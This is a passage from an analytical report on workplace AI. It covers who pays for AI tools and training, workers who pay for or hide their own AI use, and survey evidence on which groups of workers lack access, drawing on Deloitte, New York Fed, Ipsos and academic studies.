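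Even these records do not show which groups go without. The researchers knew how many active users were trainees but not how many trainees each firm employed. If trainees were 7% of the staff, they would be as likely as other staff to use the tool. If they were 20%, most of them would probably be missing out, despite heavy use by the other trainees. Some users also had no usable job title, and the records leave out staff without accounts.

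A better survey would ask the employer about named or randomly chosen employees and then ask those employees the same questions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did something similar for training in 1995. Asking employees would also reveal what employers cannot easily report, such as subscriptions that staff pay for themselves or a course that the firm offers but nobody has time to take.

### Whether firms train or hire

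A firm that needs AI skills can train its staff or hire people who already have them. The best evidence on this choice comes from a yearly survey of about 3,000 German workplaces from 2019 to 2023. *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Muehlemann, 2025) used this survey to compare changes in training at firms that started using AI and kept using it with changes over the same years at firms that never did.

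Among firms that trained apprentices, those that adopted AI took on about 14% more new ones. Firms that adopted AI were not significantly more or less likely to train apprentices at all. They did become about 4 percentage points more likely to support courses for existing staff, through paid time off or help with the cost. The increase was modest, since about 60% of firms without AI already did so. The share of staff who took part in courses did not rise significantly.

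The training that firms provided shifted towards people in highly skilled jobs, whose share of trainees had risen by 9.5 percentage points by the third year after adoption. The average increase over all years after adoption was much smaller and not statistically significant, so the shift is less certain than the rise in apprenticeships. If it is real, workers who do simple tasks are getting a smaller share of training as their firms adopt AI.

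Hiring and departures did not change significantly, which suggests that German firms adapted mainly by training. They have unusual reasons to train because the state pays for apprentices' schooling, apprentices earn much less than qualified staff, and compressed wages and job protection reduce the risk of poaching. American firms have few of these advantages.

Muehlemann does not treat the results as strictly causal, because a new manager might introduce AI and expand training at the same time. The study also leaves out firms that gave up on AI, as nearly 10% of large firms did in 2023 alone. The survey covered technologies such as deep learning and pattern recognition, mostly before generative AI spread, so its findings may not apply to firms that give office staff an AI assistant in 2026.

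Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, analysed about ten million US job adverts posted between 2018 and 2025. The share asking for AI skills rose from 1–1.5% before ChatGPT's release to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025. After adjustment for industry, education, experience and location, advertised pay for these jobs was almost 30% higher than for others.

A premium of this size adds about $21,000 a year to a job that would otherwise pay $70,000, so training an existing employee looks cheap compared with hiring. But the trained employee could then get the same premium from a rival, so the employer may keep little of the gain from training.

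The premium probably overstates what an ordinary worker could get for knowing how to use an AI assistant. The researchers counted a job as an AI job if the advert mentioned any one of 279 skills in AI and machine learning, so the group includes engineers who build AI systems as well as marketing and finance staff who use them. People with these skills may also be more able in ways that adverts don't record. If other employers would pay a bookkeeper only 2% or 3% more for being good with Copilot, the current employer has much less reason to fear poaching.

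AI jobs were also more likely than comparable jobs to advertise remote work and parental leave, but there was little sign that they were more likely to advertise tuition assistance, except at large firms outside the S&P 500. Employers competing for people with AI skills seem to offer higher pay and flexibility more readily than further education. This is weak evidence about training, because adverts do not show what firms teach their existing staff, and a firm that trains everyone in AI has no particular reason to mention it only in its AI vacancies.

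Firms' hiring plans suggest which workers might be a low priority for training. In the Atlanta Fed survey, executives expected AI to reduce hiring of workers without college degrees by 1.1% over the next 12 months and hiring of graduates by 0.8%. Both expected reductions are small, and the pattern varies by sector. Professional and business services firms expected a 1.8% reduction for workers without degrees, while manufacturers and retailers expected AI to reduce their need for graduates by 1% or more.

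### Whether firms can keep the return

Employers have more reason to pay for AI learning if its benefits stay with the firm. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) studied this at US public companies in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measuring each firm's AI investment by the share of its workers with AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the decade before. According to Babina's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a firm whose AI investment grew by one standard deviation more than average had productivity growth roughly one percentage point a year higher from 2018 to 2024. The gains took several years to build up.

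The three researchers trace these gains to organisation capital, meaning lasting knowledge specific to a firm and built into its systems, data and ways of working. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs, judging by workers' job descriptions. The insurer's agents from the earlier example would count as organisation capital. When the person who set up the claims agent leaves, the firm loses that person's skill in building agents but keeps the agent and the cleaned-up database.

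Firms can therefore keep much of the return on this kind of AI work, even when the people who do it have general skills. This may also give firms a reason to train other staff, since a claims clerk who learns the insurer's own system cannot take the full gain to a rival that lacks it.

The same investment could also make some workers' knowledge less valuable. One of Babina's examples of organisation capital is a system that codifies a firm's proprietary knowledge. Once the insurer has recorded how its most experienced clerk handles old claims, it depends less on that clerk and has less reason to train a successor. The study measures the hiring of people with AI skills, not how much firms spent on training everyone else. It is also not an experiment, so well-run firms may be quicker both to hire AI specialists and to become more productive, although Long reports that earlier productivity trends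 and industry shocks do not explain the result.

Many firms may not be building much of their own around AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, found that more than half of firms had invested in AI but that many smaller ones were only beginning to. The typical firm's capital per worker rose little, which the researchers take as a sign that firms adopt AI mostly by renting software and similar assets. Workers who leave a firm that rents the same assistant as its rivals give up little, and they can more easily use what they learned elsewhere. Babina's summary adds that the productivity gains were especially strong at firms that started with less organisation capital, so firms that now only rent their AI might gain most from building something of their own around it.

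## What workers report about who pays for the AI they use

Employers can report what they spend on AI, but they often don't know which tools their staff use. Workers at least know whether they bought a subscription themselves. The most useful recent evidence comes from American polls that Ipsos ran for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI; a British survey for the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte; and a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

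### Who supplies the tools

In early March 2026, Ipsos polled 2,021 American adults, half of whom had used an AI service in the past week. It asked the 373 who had jobs and used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes whether their employer paid for or provided the service they used at work. According to Ipsos (2026), 33% had used a service from their employer, 50% had used their own subscription or no subscription, and 11% had used both kinds. The rest weren't sure or skipped the question. Employers supplied at least some of the AI for 44% of these workers, with a margin of error of about five percentage points for a sample of this size.

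The share may be lower among everyone who uses AI at work. Ipsos did not ask people who used AI mostly at home and only occasionally for their job, and they seem less likely to have a tool from their employer.

The 50% includes both workers who pay for a subscription and workers who use a free version. Ipsos also asked all 2,021 adults whether they had a paid subscription to particular services, and the answers suggest that most of the 50% were using free versions.

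| Service | Adults who pay for a subscription themselves | Adults whose employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, including as part of Microsoft 365 | 5% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 3% |
| Google Gemini | 3% | 3% |
| Claude | 1% | 1% |

Copilot is the only one of the four that employers or schools buy much more often than individuals do. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) attributes Copilot's wide use partly to Microsoft bundling it with office software that many firms already have. Some workers may therefore have an AI tool only because their firm renewed its contract for Word and Excel.

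Free versions have limits that interrupt work. Among the 1,032 AI users in the poll, 34% had to wait at least once a month before they could send more messages, and 39% saw a prompt to upgrade at least that often. These figures include paying users, so the interruptions are probably more common among people who pay nothing.

People with paid tools use AI more for work. Among employed AI users, 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI offers two explanations without choosing between them. Employers may lead people to use AI by giving them a tool, or people who already use it heavily may ask their employer for a subscription or buy one. The kind of job probably matters too, since an analyst has more use for an AI assistant than a roofer and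 is more likely to be given one.

Results from Britain and Ireland are similar. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that among British workers who use generative AI for work, 46% use free tools, 34% use outside tools that their employer pays for, 17% use tools built in-house, and 17% pay for at least one tool themselves. Some people use several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and employers supply at most about half of users. Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) reports that only 35% of its respondents had an employer who paid for their tools.

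### Why the American polls do not show a trend

Epoch AI and Ipsos repeated their poll in July and October 2026, but they changed the question about payment each time. A rise or fall between March and October could therefore come from the wording alone.

The July poll covered 1,103 employed adults, 469 of whom had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. Ipsos asked these 469 which kind of subscription they used most of the time for each service they used at work: free, employer-provided, personal and paid, or both. Unlike the March question, this separated free users from people who pay. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the October poll of 2,015 adults, which again used a single overall question about who paid. The October poll is the first wave of a monthly series with fixed core questions, so later waves should be comparable with it.

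A teacher who uses free ChatGPT every day and the school's copy of Copilot once a week would naturally have answered "both" in March. In July, the same teacher would have reported a free plan for ChatGPT and an employer's subscription for Copilot, and Epoch AI's analysis would have classified the teacher as a free user, based on the main tool. The school would no longer count as a payer, even though the teacher's access had not changed.

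Epoch AI (2026) used the July answers to compare five groups of occupations, such as sales and office work, service work, and computing, engineering and science, with between 49 and 207 people in each. If half of the smallest group had an employer's subscription, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 61%, and would be wider after allowing for the weighting. The poll can therefore detect large differences between occupations but not moderate ones. It also covers only people who already use AI at work, so it leaves out, for example, a cleaner whose employer offers no tool and who has never tried one.

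Workers are also unsure which plan they have. In the March poll, 25% of 165 people with a paid ChatGPT subscription reported having the expensive Pro plan, while 33% reported Plus, the ordinary individual plan. Pro is unlikely to be that popular, and some of these people may have had an employer's account and picked the name that sounded closest.

### What British workers spend

Ipsos surveyed 25,000 workers for Deloitte between 7 May and 10 June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *德勤调研：英国六分之一员工自掏腰包购买AI工具用于工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, and Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* (2026). Deloitte plans to repeat the survey every six months. The firm sells advice on technology, and Business West (2026) carried its invitation to an event about what the findings mean for organisations in the region. Deloitte therefore gains when employers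 worry that their staff are ahead of them in using AI, though this is no reason to doubt the fieldwork.

About one British worker in nine pays for AI tools. *Des employés investissent presque 1 milliard de leur argent personnel* (Leclerc, 2026) reports that 63% of workers use generative AI for their job and that 17% of those users pay for a tool, which is about 11% of all workers. The most widely reported version of this finding, that one British worker in six pays, wrongly applies the 17% to all workers.

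Deloitte estimates that these workers spend £958 million a year in total. If about 34 million people work in the UK, some 3.6 million of them pay, and they spend an average of about £263 a year, or £22 a month. That is close to the price of one standard individual subscription, so the total is plausible. It probably overstates spending on work alone, because someone who buys an assistant for their job is likely to use it at home too.

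Paying personally has become less common among AI users, though not among workers as a whole. Quinn's *A Third of UK Workers Pay Out of Pocket for GenAI Tools* describes an earlier Deloitte survey in which nearly a third of users paid for their own tools. Only 25% of employees used AI for work then, so about 8% of all employees were paying, compared with about 11% in 2026. That rise is uncertain because the earlier survey had only 1,864 respondents, about 470 of whom used AI for work. The fall among users is much larger, and probably reflects new users who were content with a free version or had a tool from their employer.

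In the theory discussed earlier, employers have little reason to refuse to buy a tool, because the firm keeps the subscription when a worker leaves. Yet many workers buy their own. Deloitte surveyed 3,562 people who either paid for a tool or used one that their employer might not have approved, and let them choose several reasons. According to EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* (2026), 21% said their tools performed better than the company's, and 16% said the tools could improve their promotion prospects. Only 14% said the tools were essential to their job but their employer would not fund them. EconoTimes cautions that the answers do not establish why people used these tools or whether employers' limits drove them to look elsewhere.

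When a worker pays for AI, the employer may get most of the benefit. British users estimate that they save an average of 70 minutes a week. Over a working year of 46 weeks, that comes to about 54 hours, worth about £800 at a wage of £15 an hour. A worker who pays £263 for a subscription and fills the saved time with more work gives the employer that £800 gain for free. The worker benefits more if they use the time to finish early, or are later promoted for the extra output.

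This sum is only a rough guide because estimates of time saved differ so much. Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant, reported an average saving of 7.75 hours a week among British users, more than six times Deloitte's figure.

### Tools and training that employers do not offer

The New York Fed's survey also covers people who don't use AI, so it is better suited to showing who goes without. In November 2025, the bank added questions on AI to its Survey of Consumer Expectations, which goes to a representative sample of Americans. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports the results. The responses are now a year old, and employers have probably bought more AI tools since.

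Of the employed respondents, 37% said their workplace did not offer AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them, so nearly half had no tool from their employer. The 37% could use their own, perhaps with some risk, but the 11% would have been breaking a rule.

About 39% had used AI in their current job during the past year. The gaps between groups were wide:

| Group | Used AI at work in the past year |
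|---|---|
| College graduates | 58.7% |
| Workers without a college degree | 22.9% |
| Workers earning over $200,000 | 66.3% |
| Workers earning under $50,000 | 15.9% |
| Full-time workers | 42.7% |
| Part-time workers | 24.7% |

Lack of access may not explain all of these gaps, since some low-paid jobs involve little that an assistant could help with.

Two thirds of the people who had used AI at work said it made them more productive, but 19% said their tasks took longer because they were still learning to use it. Workers with a fixed quota would have to make up that time themselves.

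About 38% of employed respondents said training in AI tools was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any. Most of those who valued training had their present job in mind, since 68.0% expected it to make their work easier and 56.7% expected it to make them more productive. Fewer, 39.2%, said they valued it because there won't be many jobs without AI in the future.

This is a little surprising given Becker's theory, in which workers pay for training because other employers will reward them for it. These workers mostly hoped for gains in their current job, which their employer would share. But respondents could give several reasons, and a worker who becomes more productive at one firm may also expect to earn more at another.

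Among the roughly 60% who did not consider training important, 48.5% did not expect to use AI in their job. About a fifth thought people do not need training to use AI tools, or would not benefit from it.

### What workers say they would pay for training

The New York Fed also tried to measure the monetary value workers place on AI training. It asked workers whose employer offered no AI training what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. It asked workers whose employer already offered it how large a raise they would need to accept an otherwise identical job without it.

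| | Workers without AI training on offer | Workers with AI training on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pay cut accepted to gain it | Raise required to give it up |
| Average answer | 11.4% of salary | 24.2% of salary |
| Median answer | 0% | 15% |
| Answered zero | about 61% | about 26% |
| Up to 10% | about 20% | about 21% |
| More than 10% | 19% | 53% |

The New York Fed asked each worker to imagine what they would earn in the same job with and without the training, a comparison that payroll records can't provide. The drawback is that the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any money.

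The averages are hard to believe. Among workers without training, even if everyone in the middle group would give up the full 10%, they would account for only 2 points of the 11.4-point average. The other 9.4 points must come from the 19% of workers who gave higher answers, which means they offered about half their salary on average (9.4 ÷ 0.19). For someone earning $60,000, that is about $30,000 a year for a course in using AI tools. Some respondents probably misread the question or gave a large number to show enthusiasm.

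The same calculation for workers who were offered training implies that the 53% with the highest answers wanted a raise of more than 40% on average. The medians and the shares who answered zero are more trustworthy because a few extreme answers hardly affect them.

A comparison with cost supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, thirteen paid hours of learning and a year's standard seat came to $630, about 1% of a $60,000 salary. If typical workers would really give up 11.4%, or $6,840, any employer could offer the training, cut pay by 5%, and leave both sides better off. Few employers seem to have done this, which suggests that the opportunity mostly doesn't exist.

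The difference between the two groups has at least two possible explanations. One is loss aversion, the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would have paid to get it, which surveys of other workplace benefits also find. The other is selection, since people whose employer offers AI training tend to work in jobs and industries where AI is more useful, and people who care about training may have chosen such employers. The survey can't separate these explanations because each worker answered only one of the two questions. Researchers could separate them by offering training to a random half of a firm's staff and then asking everyone what it is worth to them.

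The wording may also have added to the difference. A job with no AI training at all may sound like one at a firm that is falling behind, and a worker might want a raise to compensate for that too.

### Would workers pay through their wages?

The survey partly supports Becker's prediction that workers will accept lower wages in return for general training. About 39% of workers who aren't offered training would take a pay cut to get it, and most of them would probably accept a cut of about 1%, which is what basic training in an AI assistant might cost.

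The other 61% would not give up any pay for training. By their own account, most workers would therefore be worse off if their employer cut everyone's pay by 1% to train all its staff. The prediction can still hold if workers who value training move to firms that offer it at a slightly lower wage, but the rest would then go untrained unless their employer paid for it.

Workers who answered zero may still value training. Some may be unable to live on less pay, or may already earn the legal minimum. Others may feel that job training is the employer's responsibility, or may plan to learn from free material.

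Younger workers, non-white workers, workers without a college degree and those who had been in their job for less than a year would give up significantly larger shares of their salary. For young workers this fits Becker's theory, since they have longer to benefit from training. New recruits may expect to change jobs again soon, which would make a portable skill worth more to them. Employers worried about turnover also have the least reason to train them.

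The result for workers without a degree is harder to interpret because the question asked for a percentage of salary. These workers could name a percentage twice as high as better-paid workers and still offer less money, since 10% of a $35,000 salary is $3,500 and 5% of an $80,000 salary is $4,000. Even so, they are among the groups least likely to use AI at work or to be offered training, so lack of interest does not seem to explain the whole gap.

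### Use without the employer's knowledge

Many workers who rely on their own tools don't tell their employer. In Deloitte's survey, 31% of British users, or about a fifth of all workers, said they used AI without their employer knowing. Security specialists call this "shadow AI". Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that almost one worker in ten had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Even if all of those people hid it, about half of the hidden use would involve tools the employer had not banned and might well have accepted.

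Fear may explain part of the secrecy, since 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. A worker who finishes reports in half the time has reason to keep quiet if the likely result is twice as many reports or a smaller department.

Estimates of hidden use vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | Share | What it counts |
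|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, UK, 2026 | 31% of AI users | Use without the employer's knowledge |
| Deloitte, 2025 | 43% of workers who have generative AI available at work | Use of unapproved tools |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 71% | Unauthorised use |
| Cyberhaven, a data security firm | about a third of employees | Use of AI through personal accounts |

The 43% in Deloitte's *Trust ID Workforce AI Report* (2025) covers only workers who have AI available at work, so supplying a tool evidently doesn't stop people from using others. The approved tool may be worse, or its allowance too small. According to EconoTimes, a business professor in Dubai reported one professional's complaint that the approved platform's allowance was too small for much of their work. Cyberhaven tracks how data moves at hundreds of companies, so its figure doesn't depend on what workers admit, but the company sells protection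 against the problem it measures.

Hiding AI use also makes employers less likely to pay for it later. An employer that sees good work and no sign of AI has no reason to buy licences or arrange training, and staff who hide their use can hardly ask for either. About half of British AI users said they had received no formal guidance or training, and 65% saw no convincing leadership on how their organisation should use AI.

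### What paying personally costs the worker

An average of £22 a month is a more noticeable expense for a care assistant than for a well-paid consultant. Heavy users who buy individual plans with high limits pay several times that. Workers usually pay out of taxed income, so someone who pays 28% of each extra pound in income tax and National Insurance has to earn about £365 to buy a £263 annual subscription. A firm can normally deduct the cost of a seat from its taxable profit.

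Workers who use free versions pay nothing but take a greater risk with data. James Longster, a technology lawyer at Travers Smith, told Bloomberg that an unauthorised tool is nearly always the consumer version, which trains on what people type. A worker in a hurry may not think to opt out. Cyberhaven found that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data. In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that shadow AI can expose sensitive information and leave organisations unable to trace how they reached a decision. David Chismon, an official at the centre, argued that firms can't block every AI tool and should talk openly with staff about which ones they want.

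If confidential data leaks, the employer bears most of the loss, but the worker may lose their job. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff for breaking the force's rules on AI and using personal accounts to get round blocked sites. The police watchdog is investigating an officer elsewhere for alleged gross misconduct over AI use. In a case before an employment tribunal, an employer says it dismissed a man for relying on AI-generated writing, but he says it was for raising concerns about how the company handled data.

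Such cases still seem to be rare. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer at Travers Smith, says it is early days and that employers often lack evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones. It can also be unclear whether someone was doing a work task or improving their general knowledge. Workers with an approved tool don't have to rely on going undetected.

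## Which workers lack access

Workers who buy their own AI tools or use them in secret do have access. Most American workers do not use AI regularly in their jobs, and several large surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe who they are. But the surveys measure use better than access. A worker who never opens an AI assistant might be a roofer with no use for one or a receptionist whose employer forbids it.

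The largest of these surveys, from Northeastern University, covered 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Of these, 20,275 were working, including part-time, self-employed and gig workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Time at Work* that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, and another 10% had tried it only once or twice. A third of all workers used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers.

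The respondents belong to online survey panels, so they are a nonprobability sample, not a random draw from the whole population. The researchers set quotas for age, race and gender in each state, and weighted the answers so that the sample matched the country on those traits and on education. Neither weighting nor a very large sample can correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how comfortable people are with computers.

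Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) provides a check from a smaller, random sample. Ipsos questioned 1,533 people in the labour force in June 2026. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, and lends a tablet to anyone without internet access. Of the 1,309 people with jobs, 39% used AI at work at least a few times a month, 23% rarely and 36% never. The Northeastern figure is six points higher, partly because it also counts people who use AI only once a month. The rest of the gap may mean that the Northeastern sample leans slightly towards AI users, but probably not by enough to change which groups are ahead.

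The hours saved deserve less trust, because each worker has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Education and pay

Surveys with quite different methods show that AI use varies widely with workers' education. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) gives a breakdown of the June poll. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a household survey from March 2026. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* uses a random sample of 1,163 adults from June 2025, many of them not working, so its percentages are lower. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) is based on surveys of workers every few months from December 2024, and its figures by education come from the first round.

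| Survey | What it measured | Most educated group | High-school graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | Uses AI for work at least monthly | 74% (graduate degree) | 30% |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | Uses AI at work at least a few times a month | about half (bachelor's degree) | about a quarter or fewer (including people who did not finish) |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Has used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise | 46% (bachelor's degree or higher) | 16% (including people who did not finish) |
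| Brookings, June 2025 | Uses generative AI professionally, all adults | 33% (bachelor's degree or higher) | 12% |
| Hartley and colleagues, December 2024 | Uses generative AI for the job | nearly 50% (graduate degree) | roughly 20% (including some college) |

In every survey the most educated group is about two to three times as likely to use AI at work.

Less educated workers who use AI seem to benefit almost as often as more educated users. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with graduate degrees saved at least an hour a week, or about 80% of those who used AI monthly. Among high-school graduates, 20% saved that much, or about 67% of monthly users. If high-school graduates used AI as widely as workers with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved an hour, 49% of all high-school graduates would save that much time, which would close about three quarters of the gap.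 This estimate is probably too high, since the high-school graduates who already use AI are likely to have the jobs that suit it best.

The gap by pay is about as wide. In the Northeastern survey, 54% of workers from households earning $100,000 or more saved at least an hour a week, compared with 19% of those from households earning under $50,000. Household income is a rough measure of pay because it includes other people's earnings. Hartley and colleagues asked about workers' own earnings and found that about 20% of those earning less than $50,000 used AI, compared with nearly 50% of those earning more than $200,000. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), half of the workers who earn under $50,000 and have no degree never use AI at work. Groundwork, which commissioned the June poll, campaigns on economic inequality, but Ipsos ran the fieldwork and published the questions.

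Workers who use AI also tend to have better jobs in other ways. *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), which Gallup conducted with Jobs for the Future and the Families and Workers Fund, surveyed more than 17,000 workers and rated 41% of them as having a "quality job", based on pay, safety, chances to develop, influence over decisions and control of working time. The share was 52% among employees who used AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never used it.

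The same study found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Together these figures imply that roughly 36% of people in quality jobs use AI every week, against about 23% of everyone else. AI may have improved some of those jobs, but Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, concludes that users are more likely to hold good jobs already. Part of the link also comes from how a quality job is defined, since employers score higher if they train their staff and give them a say in which technology to adopt. More than 11,000 people answered in both years of the study, so researchers could test which comes first, the better job or AI use.

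### Sex, age and seniority

In the Northeastern survey, 38% of working men and 27% of working women said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Census Bureau figures suggest that men and women differ mainly in how heavily they use AI. Among workers who had ever used it for their job, similar shares of women (32%) and men (29%) had not done so in the past week, but 30% of the men had used it every day, compared with 17% of the women.

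Women seem to get less AI training than men and to want less of it. Jobs for the Future (JFF), a nonprofit that works on education and employment, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025. In its report *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), 31% of women wanted to become more familiar with AI tools, compared with 44% of men. JFF also reports that 34% of women and 42% of men had received AI training at work. It presents these training figures as covering only people without four-year degrees, but that cannot be right, because it also reports that 31% of that group had been trained, which is lower than the figure for either women or men. The figures would fit the whole sample, of which 37% had received training.

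Some of the gap between men and women comes from the jobs they do. Brookings found that 82% of men working in health care used AI professionally, compared with 40% of women. The sample included only 147 health care workers, and their overall rate of 53% implies that about 45 were men. The 42-point gap therefore has a margin of error of at least 15 points in either direction, though chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. Men in health care are more likely than women to be doctors, while most nurses and care assistants, whose work is more hands-on, are women.

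Workers in the middle of their careers use AI the most. In the Northeastern survey, 39% of workers aged 25 to 44 saved an hour a week with AI, compared with 28% of those aged 45 to 64 and 25% of those aged 18 to 24. Brookings found a similar pattern a year earlier, with professional use highest among people aged 30 to 44. The Census Bureau reports that younger workers use AI somewhat more than older ones, but it groups everyone from 18 to 49 together, which hides the low figure for the youngest.

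A lack of knowledge about AI probably doesn't explain that low figure. In the Jobs for the Future survey, workers with up to three years' experience were more likely than other workers to feel prepared to use AI at work, and 69% of them said they understood it well, compared with 45% of other workers. Young people often start in shops, restaurants and junior office jobs, where they have less use for an AI assistant or less freedom to choose one. Of workers in their first year, 70% said their employer had never consulted them on how to use AI, compared with 56% of all workers.

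Lazer and colleagues found that time savings from AI rise steeply with seniority, and eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* reports from Gallup data that managers and company leaders were more likely than other staff to use AI frequently in late 2025. Junior staff are not necessarily reluctant, since the trainees with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts used it more heavily than their colleagues. But 22% of workers who describe themselves as having limited experience and usually following instructions told the Northeastern researchers that they expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job, compared with 9% of those who set their organisation's strategy.

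### Industry and firm size

In the Northeastern survey, 74% of information and technology workers saved at least an hour a week with AI. The figure was 54% in banking and finance and 50% in professional services, but 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality and service. The other industries fell between 22% and 37%.

Much of this difference reflects how useful AI is in each kind of work. In a Gallup poll reported by Carrier Management (2026), about six in ten AI users in managerial, health care and technology jobs said it had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with 45% of users in service jobs.

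Hartley and colleagues found that government workers, like workers in farming and mining, use AI much less than average. But much government work consists of reading documents and writing letters, so low use there more likely comes from the state's caution as an employer. They suggest that legal rules and workplace norms may explain why office and administrative staff in general use AI less than one would predict.

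Small firms are much less likely than large ones to use AI, yet their workers seem to use it about as often. In the Brookings survey, 29% of people at small businesses and 27% at larger ones used generative AI professionally. The small-business group had only 236 people, so the survey could have missed a gap of about five points in favour of large firms. It also included owners, who can choose their own tools. Still, the contrast suggests that many workers at small firms find their own AI when the firm does not supply it, and that for these workers firm size affects who pays more than whether they use AI.

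### Why people in the same job differ

Comparisons between groups of workers mix together people who do very different jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on people who do the same job. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 American adults about their work in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They matched each worker's job title to a detailed occupation and showed the worker the ten most important tasks for that occupation. The worker ticked the tasks they did and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. The sample comes from an online panel, but its figures for pay, hours and job tenure agree closely with official statistics.

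By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. The share ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. About 19% of workers were in occupations where fewer than 20% used it, and another 41% were in occupations where 20% to 50% did. A worker's occupation accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in who used AI.

A worker might not use AI for three broad reasons: the job has little use for it, the employer withholds it, or the worker declines it. Workers are excluded when their employer withholds a useful tool, or when they decline it only because they lack training. A janitor with nothing to write is not excluded when the employer doesn't buy an AI license, and neither is a translator who has tried an assistant, knows how to use it, and prefers to work without it.

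Bick and colleagues' own model makes a similar division. A worker i uses AI for a task t when

g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it,

where g_t is the gain in productivity from using AI for the task, μ_t is the cost of using it that everybody who does the task faces, ξ_i is the cost particular to the worker, and ε_it covers whatever else makes the worker find AI easier for one task than another. If g_t is small, the job has little use for AI. An employer's ban on putting patients' records into an assistant raises μ_t. Lack of training raises ξ_i, and so does dislike of AI, which is why the model cannot tell exclusion from choice.

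In an occupation where 40% of workers use AI, the job itself probably doesn't explain why the other 60% do not. Bick and colleagues also found that some workers use AI for most of what they do and others for almost nothing. The task alone explains 11% of the variation in use. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raises this only to 13%, while accounting for who the individual worker is raises it to 44%. Something else about the person or the workplace therefore matters a great deal, possibly skill, attitude, the manager or the firm's rules.

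A group can be at a real disadvantage even if belonging to it predicts little about an individual, so the small effect of adding education and sex does not mean that the gaps between groups are unimportant. The 11-point gap between men and women in the Northeastern survey, for example, would account for only about 1.4% of the variation in who saves time, because many men don't save time and many women do.

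### Clerical workers

The clearest sign of exclusion is among clerical workers. Bick and colleagues predicted how many workers in an occupation would use AI, based on its use in occupations where other researchers had judged that language models could speed up tasks to a similar degree. They then compared this prediction with actual use.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
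| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

About a third of workers in the occupation of the claims clerk from the earlier examples use AI, but the share predicted from the ratings is well over half. That prediction is an average for similarly rated jobs, where some workers also lack access, so the share with full access might be even higher.

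Bick and colleagues suggest several explanations for the shortfall among clerical workers. These workers may have weaker computer skills or little incentive to work faster. Their jobs also follow standard procedures, involve confidential data, and must meet legal requirements. Chief executives and teachers need less permission because they have more freedom to decide how they work. If this is right, much of the shortfall comes from employers' rules and a lack of training, and it falls mostly on women, who hold most clerical jobs.

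Some of the shortfall may come from the ratings instead. A receptionist spends much of the day greeting visitors and answering the phone, which a rating of written tasks can miss. The estimates for small occupations are also imprecise, because Bick and colleagues included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With 20 people, a true rate of 50% could easily appear as 30% or 70%. That may be why 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers and 61% of construction equipment operators appear to use generative AI, far above the predicted rates. The shortfall among clerks is more convincing because it appears in six related occupations, and because Hartley and colleagues found the same shortfall among office and administrative staff in a separate survey.

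### How many are excluded, and how many decline

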